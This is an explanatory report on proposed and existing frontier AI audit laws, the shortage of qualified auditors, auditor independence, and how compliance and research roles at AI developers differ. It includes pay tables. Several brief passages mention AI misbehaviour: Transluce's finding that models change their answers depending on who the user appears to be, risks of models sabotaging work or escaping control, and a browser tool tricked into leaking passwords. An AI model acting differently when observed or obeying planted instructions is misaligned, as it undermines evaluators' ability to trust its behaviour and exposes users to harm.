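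The text that the Massachusetts Senate passed does not list a missed audit among the violations that carry a fine, but it does penalise a developer for failing to publish a required document. A developer that skipped its audit would have no audit summary to publish, so it could probably still face a penalty.

Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains why the scheme may fail. The House passed its version of the bill without any frontier AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers began trying to agree on a common text on 30 July and had not finished by 3 December. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January 2027. The amendment would start the audits and evaluations on 1 January, so a late deal would probably need a new date.

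Anthropic supports the proposal and has split from Google and OpenAI over the evaluations, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI warned that the proposal would cause confusion, according to Ryan (2026) in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create two levels of requirements. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they comply with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO, licensed by the government, would assess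 whether the developer's safety practices are adequate.

The bill requires developers to reduce catastrophic risk to an "adequate" degree, which means enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. For example, a model might speed up vaccine research but also help someone make a dangerous virus. An evaluator can test both abilities, but weighing them takes someone who can estimate how many lives faster vaccines would save. An IVO might therefore employ economists or public health experts alongside its testers.

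An IVO would also need its own researchers. To get a licence, it would have to show how its methods will keep up with changes in frontier models, and it would lose the licence if those methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified proved insufficiently safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

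The bill would also create government jobs. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs, review incident reports and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, an article for the news site Transformer, Irwin (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass this Congress, although both safety advocates and AI companies praised its audit provisions.

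### How many auditors the schemes would need

None of the schemes sets a number of staff, but a rough calculation shows how much they differ. Assume that each covers ten developers and that one compliance audit takes 80 person-days, or four people for a month. Assume also that each Massachusetts evaluation takes 240 person-days, the earlier estimate for a full EU assessment of four risks, and that a developer needs three a year. At 220 working days a year, the totals are:

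Illinois: 10 × 80 = 800 person-days, or about 3.6 person-years.

Massachusetts: 10 × (80 + 3 × 240) = 8,000 person-days, or about 36 person-years.

If six of the ten developers were large enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, and each IVO assigned four people full-time, the bill would require about 28 person-years of work, including the yearly audits. All of these inputs are guesses. The ratio between Illinois and Massachusetts is more informative than the totals, because it comes mainly from the difference between checking records and testing models three times a year.

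The budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) gives a sense of the cost. AVERI is a nonprofit that develops standards for AI audits but does not conduct them. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million towards the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, as Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported. The full budget works out at

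$13 million ÷ (14 people × 2 years) = about $464,000 per person per year.

This figure covers all of AVERI's running costs, so it is not a salary. At the same rate, the 36 person-years for Massachusetts would cost about $17 million a year, or $1.7 million per developer. Specialised testing would cost more. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but finding 36 suitable people could be much harder.

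### The evidence for a shortage

Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff IVOs for a scheme as demanding as the one in Massachusetts, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law professor who teaches some of these skills, told her that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions an audit raises. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not consider the problem insurmountable.

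This is informed opinion, and nobody quoted gives a count of qualified people or unfilled posts. Purser's employer also campaigns for audits and would benefit from more money for the field. Still, people with different interests describe the same problem. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column for an accounting publication, Bramwell (2026) complained that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Kahn reported that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers.

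The size of the shortage depends on what an audit has to cover. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because an auditor cannot check work that nobody on the team understands. By that standard, an audit firm would need its own specialists in training data, computer security and model training. An Illinois auditor who only checks whether promised tests took place could manage with far fewer specialists. The shortage is therefore probably mild for compliance audits and severe for judgements about whether a model is safe.

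AI could do some of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with a small team that had to analyse about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team used AI to do this and spent about $400,000 on access to the models. That is nearly the yearly cost of one AVERI employee, and no team that size could have read everything itself. But the investigators remained unsure whether the AI's findings were true. Using AI this way reduces the number of people needed to read the records but creates a need for people who can check the AI's conclusions.

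### How to find more auditors

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, told Kahn that mixed teams could ease the shortage. A team might combine people from an audit firm, a security-testing company, a safety nonprofit and a university. Nobody would need every skill, and most members could come from professions much larger than model evaluation, but at least one would still need to understand frontier models well enough to direct the others.

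Existing audit firms may be keen to take part. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. She called the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole in a White House agreement on AI (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her company would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but accreditation would also help a state tell a competent new audit firm from an incompetent one.

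Lawmakers can also phase in the work. The main difference between the three schemes is whether the duty waits for the auditors:

- Illinois gives everyone about 18 months between the signing of the law and the start of the audit duty.
- The Massachusetts amendment starts the evaluations in January 2027 but gives the attorney general a year after the act takes effect to produce a plan for building up the evaluators. The plan would include standards for their qualifications and support for new organisations.
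- The FRONTIER Act would not require IVO assessments until a year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client.

The FRONTIER Act's approach does not require companies to hire people they cannot find. Its weakness, shared with the EU exemption for companies that cannot find an evaluator, is that a shortage postpones the duty. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on another bill. Jacobs told Irwin that under it, the government would do some of the assessments itself until there were enough IVOs.

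Opponents of the Massachusetts scheme cite the shortage of auditors as a reason to delay it. The technology trade groups CCIA and SIIA (2026) want the state to establish whether credible auditors exist, and what standards they would use, before it requires audits. A rushed scheme could produce poor audits that give the public false confidence. But few people will train as auditors, and few firms will recruit them, while there are no clients. A law with a fixed start date a year or two away would address both concerns better than an open-ended study, because firms could hire expecting work.

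### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under most of these proposals, the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer. It may lose that income to a competitor if it writes a harsh report, but a mild report would hurt it only if something later goes badly wrong and people blame the audit.

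The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have to pay for the harm its client caused, so it would lose money by underestimating the risk. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion of damage, and the true chance of a full payout is 1% a year, which makes the average cost $10 million a year. If the insurer accepted an assessment of 0.1% and charged $2 million a year, it would lose an average of $8 million a year. Insurers would therefore want strict evaluators, and would probably hire some.

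Compulsory insurance has at least two problems. A catastrophe could cost far more than an insurer owns, and an insurer that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to distinguish a $50 billion disaster from a $500 billion one. Insurers also price most risks from past claims, and there are hardly any for catastrophes caused by AI. They would have to rely on model evaluations, so compulsory insurance would change who employs the evaluators without reducing the number needed. Brundage expects insurers to demand audits, and an insurer that specialises in AI has donated to AVERI, so insurance and audits could also work together.

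Supporters of audits can reply that the law can limit the conflict of interest while still letting the developer choose its auditor. The FRONTIER Act forbids payment that depends on the result of a compliance audit and bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. An IVO would send its assessment reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes to a finished report before officials saw it. The Massachusetts amendment requires evaluators to disclose their funding and allows public or pooled money to pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes making a separate body responsible for accreditation and funding. Only pooled or public funding directly weakens the auditor's financial incentive to satisfy the developer, and only if the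 developer can no longer choose the auditor.

The shortage creates a conflict of interest, because an evaluator's next employer may be the company under evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, for not covering recent employment and pending job offers. In his hypothetical example, a developer offers an evaluator four times the evaluator's salary during the evaluation. The standard would permit this, though the example is not evidence that anyone has softened a report. The risk grows as developers compete harder for evaluators. Banning evaluators from joining a client for a year or two after an evaluation would help, but it would also make audit work less attractive to potential evaluators.

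AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs, and that Virginia has ordered a study of them. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed this year. In Connecticut, certification would help a company in court, so companies would hire IVOs even though no law requires it.

### Voluntary access

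The leading developers have begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

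Six people at one company is more than the 3.6 person-years per developer estimated above for Massachusetts. Ten developers with teams that size would need 60 people. METR already appears on both companies' lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work.

Embedded assessors may learn more than visiting auditors. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents are useless if nobody can explain them. But he also thinks that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

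An embedded assessor who uses a model through a staff account may also need to check whether it behaves the same way for an ordinary customer. Transluce found that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer more cautiously when the user appears to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average.

A company that grants access voluntarily can end it, for example after a damaging report or a change of leadership. An evaluation organisation therefore has to decide whether to give permanent contracts to people whose work depends on one client's goodwill. Under the Massachusetts amendment, a developer could replace its evaluator but would have to hire another within months. The total work available would be much steadier, even if no single organisation could count on getting it.

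### Staffing the EU AI Office

Regulators need some of the same people as auditors, because an audit report has little effect if nobody in government can judge its quality, and because the EU AI Office can also run its own evaluations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code asked for 100 staff to work on AI safety and 200 in all. With 5 to 15 companies to supervise, 100 safety staff would be about 7 to 20 per company.

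When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. They were to cover research, innovation and policy as well as regulation, so even a fully staffed office could have well under 100 people working on safety. It is unclear how many work on safety now.

Pay and citizenship rules make it hard for the EU AI Office to recruit enough evaluators. EU salaries follow published grades and do not include company shares, which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing developer. EU institutions also normally recruit only EU citizens, which rules out many evaluators from the United States and Britain. The office can offer recruits influence and a chance to do public service, and it can appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. But developers need the same experts' organisations for their own outside testing, and an expert who has just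 worked for a developer may not be independent enough.

Slow recruitment worsens the shortage, even if the office has the money and the posts. Suppose specialists stay for 30 months on average before a company hires them away, and replacing each one takes nine months. Every post is then empty for 9 of every 39 months, so an office with 100 posts has about 77 people at work. If replacement took three months, it would have about 91. The office would gain 14 specialists without adding posts, while it is considering its first investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

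## Compliance roles and research roles compared

Auditors and regulators compete for staff with AI developers, which employ some people to test models and others to check that the company keeps its legal promises. Anthropic divides its documents similarly, with one framework for complying with the law and a separate policy that it follows voluntarily.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail such plans. According to Anthropic, the framework covers the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of a model sabotaging people's work or escaping their control. It sets out tiers for rating what a model can do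 and explains how the company protects its models from theft and responds to incidents.

The voluntary document is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to achieve some of the old policy's safeguards alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the risks. It also commits to publishing a list of safety goals and grading its own progress, but not to achieving them.

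| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meet SB 53 and other legal duties | Set out what Anthropic considers best practice |
| Meaning of catastrophic risk | The definition in the relevant law | The plain meaning, such as a threat to human existence |
| If Anthropic breaks a promise | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 | No automatic fine; staff can report it and the company must investigate |
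| If Anthropic changes the text | It must publish and justify a material change within 30 days | The board approves the change and the company publishes it by the day it takes effect |

Anthropic says it keeps two documents so that the voluntary policy can concentrate on the most important measures instead of growing to cover every legal duty. The split also reduces legal risk, because California could seek a fine if the company put an ambitious goal in the compliance framework and missed it. Anthropic can also revise the voluntary policy freely, and it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

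SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, so a dishonest Risk Report could be illegal even though no law requires Anthropic to write one. A compliance officer therefore has reason to read the report before publication.

Anthropic describes much of the compliance framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years, and when it endorsed the bill, it said the same of many other frontier companies. Anthropic had an interest in presenting itself as already responsible, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* supports the broader claim, counting 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks since 2023. If the practices were largely in place, the compliance framework mainly required drafting and legal review, and few new testers.

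Companies also need people to check compliance with voluntary policies. Anthropic promises that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and it has a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy. Those jobs would exist without SB 53, but the law makes such checks more valuable because the state has little ability to do them itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

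### Three jobs in detail

Job advertisements are the best public evidence of how developers divide this work, though companies write them to attract applicants and the actual job may differ. Three advertisements from 2026 or shortly before describe a research role, a compliance role and a hybrid of the two.

The research role comes from OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Preparedness*, which was online in June 2026. The Preparedness team studies catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. The researcher is responsible for the "scientific validity" of the team's evaluations, which means designing new tests and keeping old ones from becoming outdated or failing unnoticed. For example, a software update might break the tool that a model uses to run code during a test, which would lower its score and make the model look safer than it is. The researcher has to notice this before anyone relies on the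 score.

OpenAI asks for experience in machine-learning engineering or another relevant technical field and the ability to think like an attacker, but not for knowledge of any AI law. The researcher must still produce auditable records, including capability reports and material for system cards, which a compliance team also needs.

Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* (2026) describes the compliance role, which is based in Dublin. Anthropic advertised it on 12 June and again on 12 August 2026, ten days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The officer designs and runs the company's programme for complying with the EU AI Act and other frontier AI rules, reviews documents meant for regulators and reports regularly to the board. Anthropic prefers candidates with at least eight years in regulatory compliance and counts experience with the EU AI Act or SB 53 as an advantage. Candidates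 should know how companies develop and evaluate AI systems, but they do not need a technical background.

The officer also has to define a "testing and monitoring program", which means testing the company's controls, the routine checks that show it is doing what it promised. An evaluator tests whether a model can break into a computer network, while a compliance officer tests whether the right executive saw that result before the launch. Anyone who searched job advertisements for the word "testing" would count both as the same kind of work.

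This post is unusually strong evidence that the rules create compliance jobs. Anthropic says it needs a "dedicated owner" for the programme because frontier AI regulation is maturing, and expects the officer to build a small team. The post is much weaker evidence about evaluators, because the officer doesn't evaluate models.

Anthropic advertised a hybrid role, *Technical Policy Lead, Government & Third-Party Safety Partnerships*, and accepted applications until 5 January 2026. The lead manages the company's work with outside evaluators, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test frontier models. This includes deciding which requests for cooperation to accept, helping lawyers negotiate agreements and arranging access to models.

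Candidates need enough technical experience to discuss evaluation methods with the people who devise them, and must be familiar with "safety standards" such as Anthropic's own policy and the EU Code of Practice. The job would probably exist without the Code, because the company already had voluntary partnerships to manage. But the Code now requires signatories to use outside evaluators for many releases, so some of the work also helps Anthropic comply.

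Anthropic wanted someone who had worked at or with a government institute or an independent evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research. A developer that fills such a post may therefore hire an experienced person away from the organisations that would supply outside audits.

The table compares the three posts. The entries on publishing and failure are inferred from the duties, since the advertisements do not address them directly.

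| | Research: OpenAI Preparedness researcher | Compliance: Anthropic AI Compliance Officer | Hybrid: Anthropic partnerships lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | Evaluations and records of their results | Controls, policies and checked regulatory documents | Agreements and joint tests with outside evaluators |
| Who reads it | Leaders deciding whether to launch a model | Regulators, auditors and the board | Outside evaluators and Anthropic's safety, policy and legal teams |
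| Deadline | The next model launch | Legal deadlines and a regular schedule of checks | Tests before and after a launch |
| Qualifications | Technical research or engineering experience | Experience running a compliance programme | Technical background and experience with outside evaluators |
| Reporting line | Preparedness team, part of Safety Systems | Head of Integrity & Compliance | International Policy team |
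| Freedom to publish | Possible, but the company can keep dangerous or secret findings private | Very little, because most of the work is confidential | Can speak at conferences, within the limits of agreements |
| Yearly pay | $310,000–460,000 | €200,000–255,000 | $230,000–265,000 |
| What counts as failure | A test makes a dangerous model look safe | The company misses a duty or makes a claim it cannot support | An outside evaluator starts too late or lacks the access it needs |

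The difference in deadlines can matter even when a company sets them itself. Anthropic's voluntary policy once called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated model improvements. In October 2024, the company extended this to six months because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. The EU Code also uses a six-month interval for updates, so a research team working under both documents has some protection from constant retesting. A major release can still bring the date forward.

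### Similar jobs at other developers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, separates compliance and research roles particularly clearly. In May 2026 it was advertising two London posts titled *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, whose holders would look for new ways frontier models could cause harm and new ways to measure the risk. It wanted applicants who were comfortable with research that has no achievable "right answer", and considered a record of publications at major machine-learning conferences an advantage.

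By August, Google DeepMind was also advertising for a *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind*. The manager turns new outside standards into practices for launching models and complying with rules. The duties include arranging government evaluations, negotiating how to disclose incidents across borders and proposing criteria for auditors. The manager could therefore influence the rules that the company's own auditors would later have to follow. The company asks for seven years of experience in public policy, national security or the AI industry, three of them focused on frontier AI safety and governance.

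Meta divides the work in a similar way, although it refused to sign the EU Code. Meta's *Research Engineer, Preparedness* (2026), from 18 May, describes a job building evaluations of cyber, chemical and biological risks and writing them up for company leaders. *Program Manager, MSL Safety & Preparedness* (2026), which followed twelve days later, describes a job drafting safety assessments, tracking the company's safety commitments and coordinating data from tests. (MSL is Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds Meta's frontier models.) Neither advertisement names the EU AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Meta must comply with the first two, so a job may still relate to a law that its advertisement doesn't name.

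Microsoft's *Technical Program Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from March, describes a post that involves putting safety and governance practices into effect for the company's frontier models. A version of the advertisement, *Technical Program Manager, Responsible AI*, asks for familiarity with frontier AI governance frameworks and emerging AI regulation. The job is closer to a hybrid of compliance and research than to pure compliance, because the manager works with the teams building the models.

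xAI's nearest equivalent is a security job. xAI's *Sr. Security Engineer* was still online in August 2026, more than six months after the company posted it. The engineer handles audits under the EU AI Act and several security standards, such as SOC 2, which business customers often ask about. Much of the work is to automate the collection of evidence. For instance, a program could check every night that only authorised staff can reach a model's weights and save the result for an auditor. xAI also wants someone who can tell serious risks from "compliance theater".

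Two other xAI advertisements show that the mention of a law can be weak evidence that the law created the job. xAI's *Privacy (EMEA) & Governance Risk Compliance Lead*, which covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa, lists the EU AI Act among the rules the company must follow. xAI's *Governance, Risk, and Compliance Lead* has an almost identical list, with "AI ethics guidelines" in place of the Act. xAI may have wanted to fill the first job anyway, and the EU law may have changed only one phrase in the advertisement.

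None of the three posts in the earlier table mentions New York's RAISE Act, nor do those at Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic's compliance officer advertisement names California's SB 53 but covers New York only under the general heading of US state rules. A company has little reason to list each statute if it expects one team to meet both states' similar duties.

### What the jobs pay

OpenAI has advertised much higher pay for a research role than for a compliance role. In August 2026, it offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, who would both build evaluations and develop safeguards. Its listing for a *GRC Program Manager, Product and Customer Trust*, online in June, offered $216,000 to $252,000. GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance, the usual name for a department that sets internal rules and shows auditors and customers that the company follows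 them.

The company pays still less for two coordinating jobs. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* (2026) runs the safety review of new models. OpenAI's *Compliance Program Manager* (2026) handles the compliance programme day to day, including training, internal investigations and reporting.

| Job | Kind of work | Yearly base pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness researcher | Research | $310,000–460,000 |
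| OpenAI, frontier risk mitigations researcher | Research | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI, GRC programme manager | Compliance | $216,000–252,000 |
| OpenAI, safety programme manager | Coordination | $162,000–240,000 |
| OpenAI, compliance programme manager | Compliance | $162,000–180,000 |
| Meta, Preparedness research engineer | Research | $154,003–217,000 |
| Meta, safety programme manager | Coordination and compliance | $189,000–258,000 |
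| Google DeepMind, governance manager | Governance and compliance | $188,000–205,000 |

The midpoint of the Preparedness researcher's salary range is $385,000, about 65% more than the GRC manager's midpoint of $234,000. The lowest researcher salary is above the highest GRC manager salary, so an OpenAI evaluator who became a GRC manager would take a pay cut.

Meta reverses the order, with the midpoint of its programme manager's pay range about 20% higher than the research engineer's. Seniority probably explains much of this, since Meta asks for at least eight years of experience for the manager and three for the engineer. In January 2026, Anthropic offered $270,000 to $345,000 for a senior compliance specialist (*Security GRC Specialist*), more than it offered the partnerships lead.

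These figures are base salaries, excluding shares, from a handful of posts in different cities. They show that compliance work doesn't always pay less than research, but they aren't enough to estimate average earnings in either profession.

### How a test result reaches a regulator

The advertisements and Anthropic's policy suggest how a result might pass through a company. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, worried about attacks on hospital networks, has a safety framework with a specific tier. The tier covers models that can take over a small network without human help in at least half of attempts. A researcher runs the test 20 times, and the model succeeds 6 times, or 30%.

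With only 20 attempts, the 95% confidence range for the true success rate runs from about 15% to 52%, so the model could have reached the tier. The researcher records this uncertainty, along with the tools the model had, the time limit and the steps taken to switch off its refusals.

A programme manager then collects the result for the launch decision. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* job, for example, involves combining information from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff. The manager might summarise the test as "30%, below the tier", which is easy to use in a meeting but leaves out the chance that the true rate is above 50%.

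The internal experts who assess the risks for Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports also draft the reports, so the researchers' knowledge is less likely to get lost. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the method. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate, and share the report and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company.

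A report for a regulator needs another check. Anthropic's advertisement calls the compliance officer an "accountable reviewer" of such documents. A reviewer at the hospital developer would compare the sentence "the model is below the tier" with the researcher's record and see that the range reaches 52%. The company could then weaken the sentence or gather more evidence. Suppose the review prompts the researcher to run the test another 60 times, for a total of 24 successes in 80 attempts. The success rate is still 30%, but the range narrows to about 21% to 41%, which supports the original sentence.

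The result can now go into the Model Report for the EU AI Office, and a shorter version can go into the transparency report for California. If the AI Office later asks why one run counted as a success, a lawyer may write the reply but will probably have to ask the researcher. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI and Product Compliance* describes a job for the company's main legal expert on the EU AI Act, who also translates legal duties into requirements for engineers. Such a lawyer can explain what the Act requires but is unlikely to know what happened in that run.

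The reviewer can catch only some kinds of error. Suppose the researcher gave the model one hour for each attack, but the model would succeed 70% of the time with ten hours. The record, the summary and the Model Report would be consistent, but all three would understate the danger. Only someone who understands how attackers work and what the model can do with more time, usually another evaluator, would notice.

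### Where the division breaks down

The EU Code requires state-of-the-art testing, so complying with it can require new research. If the hospital developer's next model succeeds in every run, somebody has to invent a harder test. That is a research role because its main output is a new method, even though a legal duty created the task. Someone who reruns the old test on a minor release is doing work closer to compliance, perhaps in the same team and under the same job title. The Code's qualifications for evaluation teams also fit this mixture, since they favour researchers and experienced specialists.

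Biological risk shows how hard the research can be. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Expertise in regulation cannot resolve this scientific uncertainty, yet the company still has to write down a conclusion and justify it.

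Some jobs openly combine the two kinds of work. Anthropic's *Product Policy Manager, Frontier Risk* role, which was online in March 2026 with pay of $245,000 to $285,000, involves reviewing new products for safety and designing and running evaluations for products that need their own. For example, a new tool that lets a model control a web browser might need a test of whether it could be tricked into sending someone's passwords to a thief. The manager would design the test and use the result to recommend safeguards or changes to the product.

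xAI did something similar on the research side in xAI's *AI Engineer & Researcher, Safety & Societal Impact*, which was online in April 2025. Its researchers would develop new evaluations and use the results to improve the company's risk management framework. In a large company, a policy team might write that framework. In a smaller one, the person who finds a weakness in a model may also have to write the rule for dealing with it.

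Some outside evaluators also do both compliance and research work. METR is best known for research on what models can do, but its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that a developer's compliance department could use directly. The template draws mainly on the EU Code. Anthropic's policy requires a similar combination of skills from the people who review its Risk Reports. They must be experts in evaluating dangerous capabilities and in how those evaluations can mislead, and must be willing to criticise the company in public.

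OpenAI uses the phrase "auditable artifacts" in describing its Preparedness researcher role, and Meta uses "auditable technical artifacts" for its research engineer. Both companies say the records should support high-stakes launches, and both name their own leaders as readers, so the wording does not necessarily show that legal duties have reached research teams. A chief executive deciding whether to release a model has good reason to want a reliable record even if no regulator will see it.

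Google DeepMind was already recruiting for this kind of work before the EU duties began. Its job listing *Research Engineering Manager, Responsibility & Safety Evaluations*, online in April 2025, sought a manager for "assurance evaluations", which inform the people who decide on releases. Like a compliance team, those evaluators produced evidence for a decision, but their audience was the company's own decision-makers.

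The division between compliance and research roles is clearest in work that doesn't depend on understanding a model's behaviour. A compliance officer can log letters from regulators, train staff and check that a report went out on time without knowing how to run an evaluation. Researchers don't need to know the deadline for an incident report to invent a test. But the two have to work together when the company must claim in writing that a model is safe enough.

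### Compliance jobs that predate the rules

Anthropic was recruiting for risk and compliance work in 2024, before any of the frontier AI duties applied. One post was for a risk manager on the team behind its Responsible Scaling Policy, who would run "fire drills" to test whether the policy would work under pressure, help brief executives and the board, and maintain confidential channels for staff to report problems. A drill might begin with an invented warning that a new model had crossed a danger threshold just before its launch. The risk manager would then see who stopped the launch and how long it took.

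The EU Code and SB 53 later required similar work, including overseeing risk and protecting staff who report dangers. The risk manager's job shows that a company can want this work because it takes its own promises seriously or wants outsiders to believe them.

The other 2024 post, in Anthropic's security department, was for someone with three to five years of experience to lead audits and earn the company security certifications that mattered to customers. Anthropic's *Security GRC Specialist* advertisement, online in January 2026, describes the team in the same words and lists many of the same tasks. But Anthropic asked for at least eight years of experience this time, and added meeting "regulatory obligations" to the reasons for earning certifications.

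The added phrase could reflect the new laws, since SB 53 had just taken effect. It could equally refer to privacy or security law, because the job covers both and the advertisement names no AI statute. Anthropic had also grown and gained larger customers, which could explain why it wanted someone more senior. At most, the comparison shows that regulation became an additional reason for a job Anthropic already needed because of its customers.

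Other developers had started hiring too. In spring 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for an *AGI Safety Manager*, the first operational employee to support its AGI Safety Council, an internal committee on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). By late 2024, OpenAI was advertising for a *Compliance Program Manager* in a department that the advertisement describes as providing security assurances and supporting sales, products and research.

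Some early job postings did anticipate the law. In October 2024, while experts were still drafting the EU Code, Meta was recruiting an *AI Policy Manager* in London, whose work would include the AI Act and its codes of practice. OpenAI's *European AI Safety Policy Lead*, online in February 2025, asked for a technical background and the ability to judge how proposed laws would affect the company's products. Both jobs concerned rules that did not yet apply, and both companies had an interest in influencing the final text.

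By 30 May 2025, about two months before the EU duties began, OpenAI had moved on to preparing for compliance. OpenAI's *Senior Legal Program Manager* (2025) is a job posting for someone with at least six years of experience to build systems for documenting compliance and coordinate replies to regulators. The timing fits the AI Act, but the job also covered privacy and rules across the United States, Europe and Asia, so OpenAI might have needed the same person even if the EU had postponed its rules for frontier models.

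## How much hiring the rules have caused

Job advertisements show that some developers have recruited because of the rules, but not how many people they have hired. Several organisations have counted vacancies on a larger scale, but their counts cover much more than frontier evaluation, and none separates the effect of the laws from the effects of stronger models, incidents or customers' demands.

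The rules have probably created few jobs. A reasonable guess is dozens, or a few hundred including regulators and outside evaluators, with most of the jobs in compliance. This guess is based on how few companies the rules cover and what those companies must do. The vacancy counts can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### Counting the names of laws

Lane (2026), in *Five Hundred Eighteen Companies Hire For Sarbanes-Oxley And One For The Colorado*, searched job postings for the names of laws to check how much regulation had turned into paid work. He found 518 companies hiring for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US accounting law of 2002, and one hiring for the Colorado AI Act.

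The Colorado result is weak evidence about frontier rules, because that law concerns automated decisions about people rather than the most capable models. Few companies would recruit for it anyway while its requirements were unsettled. Colorado repealed the act in May 2026 and replaced it with one that starts on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). The replacement has narrower duties (Epstein Becker Green 2026, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*). In late October, the US Chamber of Commerce was still asking the state to change its draft rules (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

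Sarbanes-Oxley has had 24 years to become a standard item on an accountant's CV, and applicants recognise the skill when an employer asks for "Sarbanes-Oxley experience". Frontier AI law has no such shorthand yet, so a developer may describe the same duties without naming a statute, as Meta does.

The totals also depend on whose postings the researcher collects. Lane's data for that quarter included 209 companies that sell software interfaces and 775 large enterprises, according to *Two Hundred Nine API Companies And Seven Hundred Seventy-Five Enterprises Hire* (Lane, 2026). If the 518 companies hiring for Sarbanes-Oxley came from this group, they made up just over half of it. TheirStack's *Companies complying with Sarbanes Oxley Compliance (SOX)*, which also relies on job postings, lists 46,846 companies, about 90 times as many as the 518.

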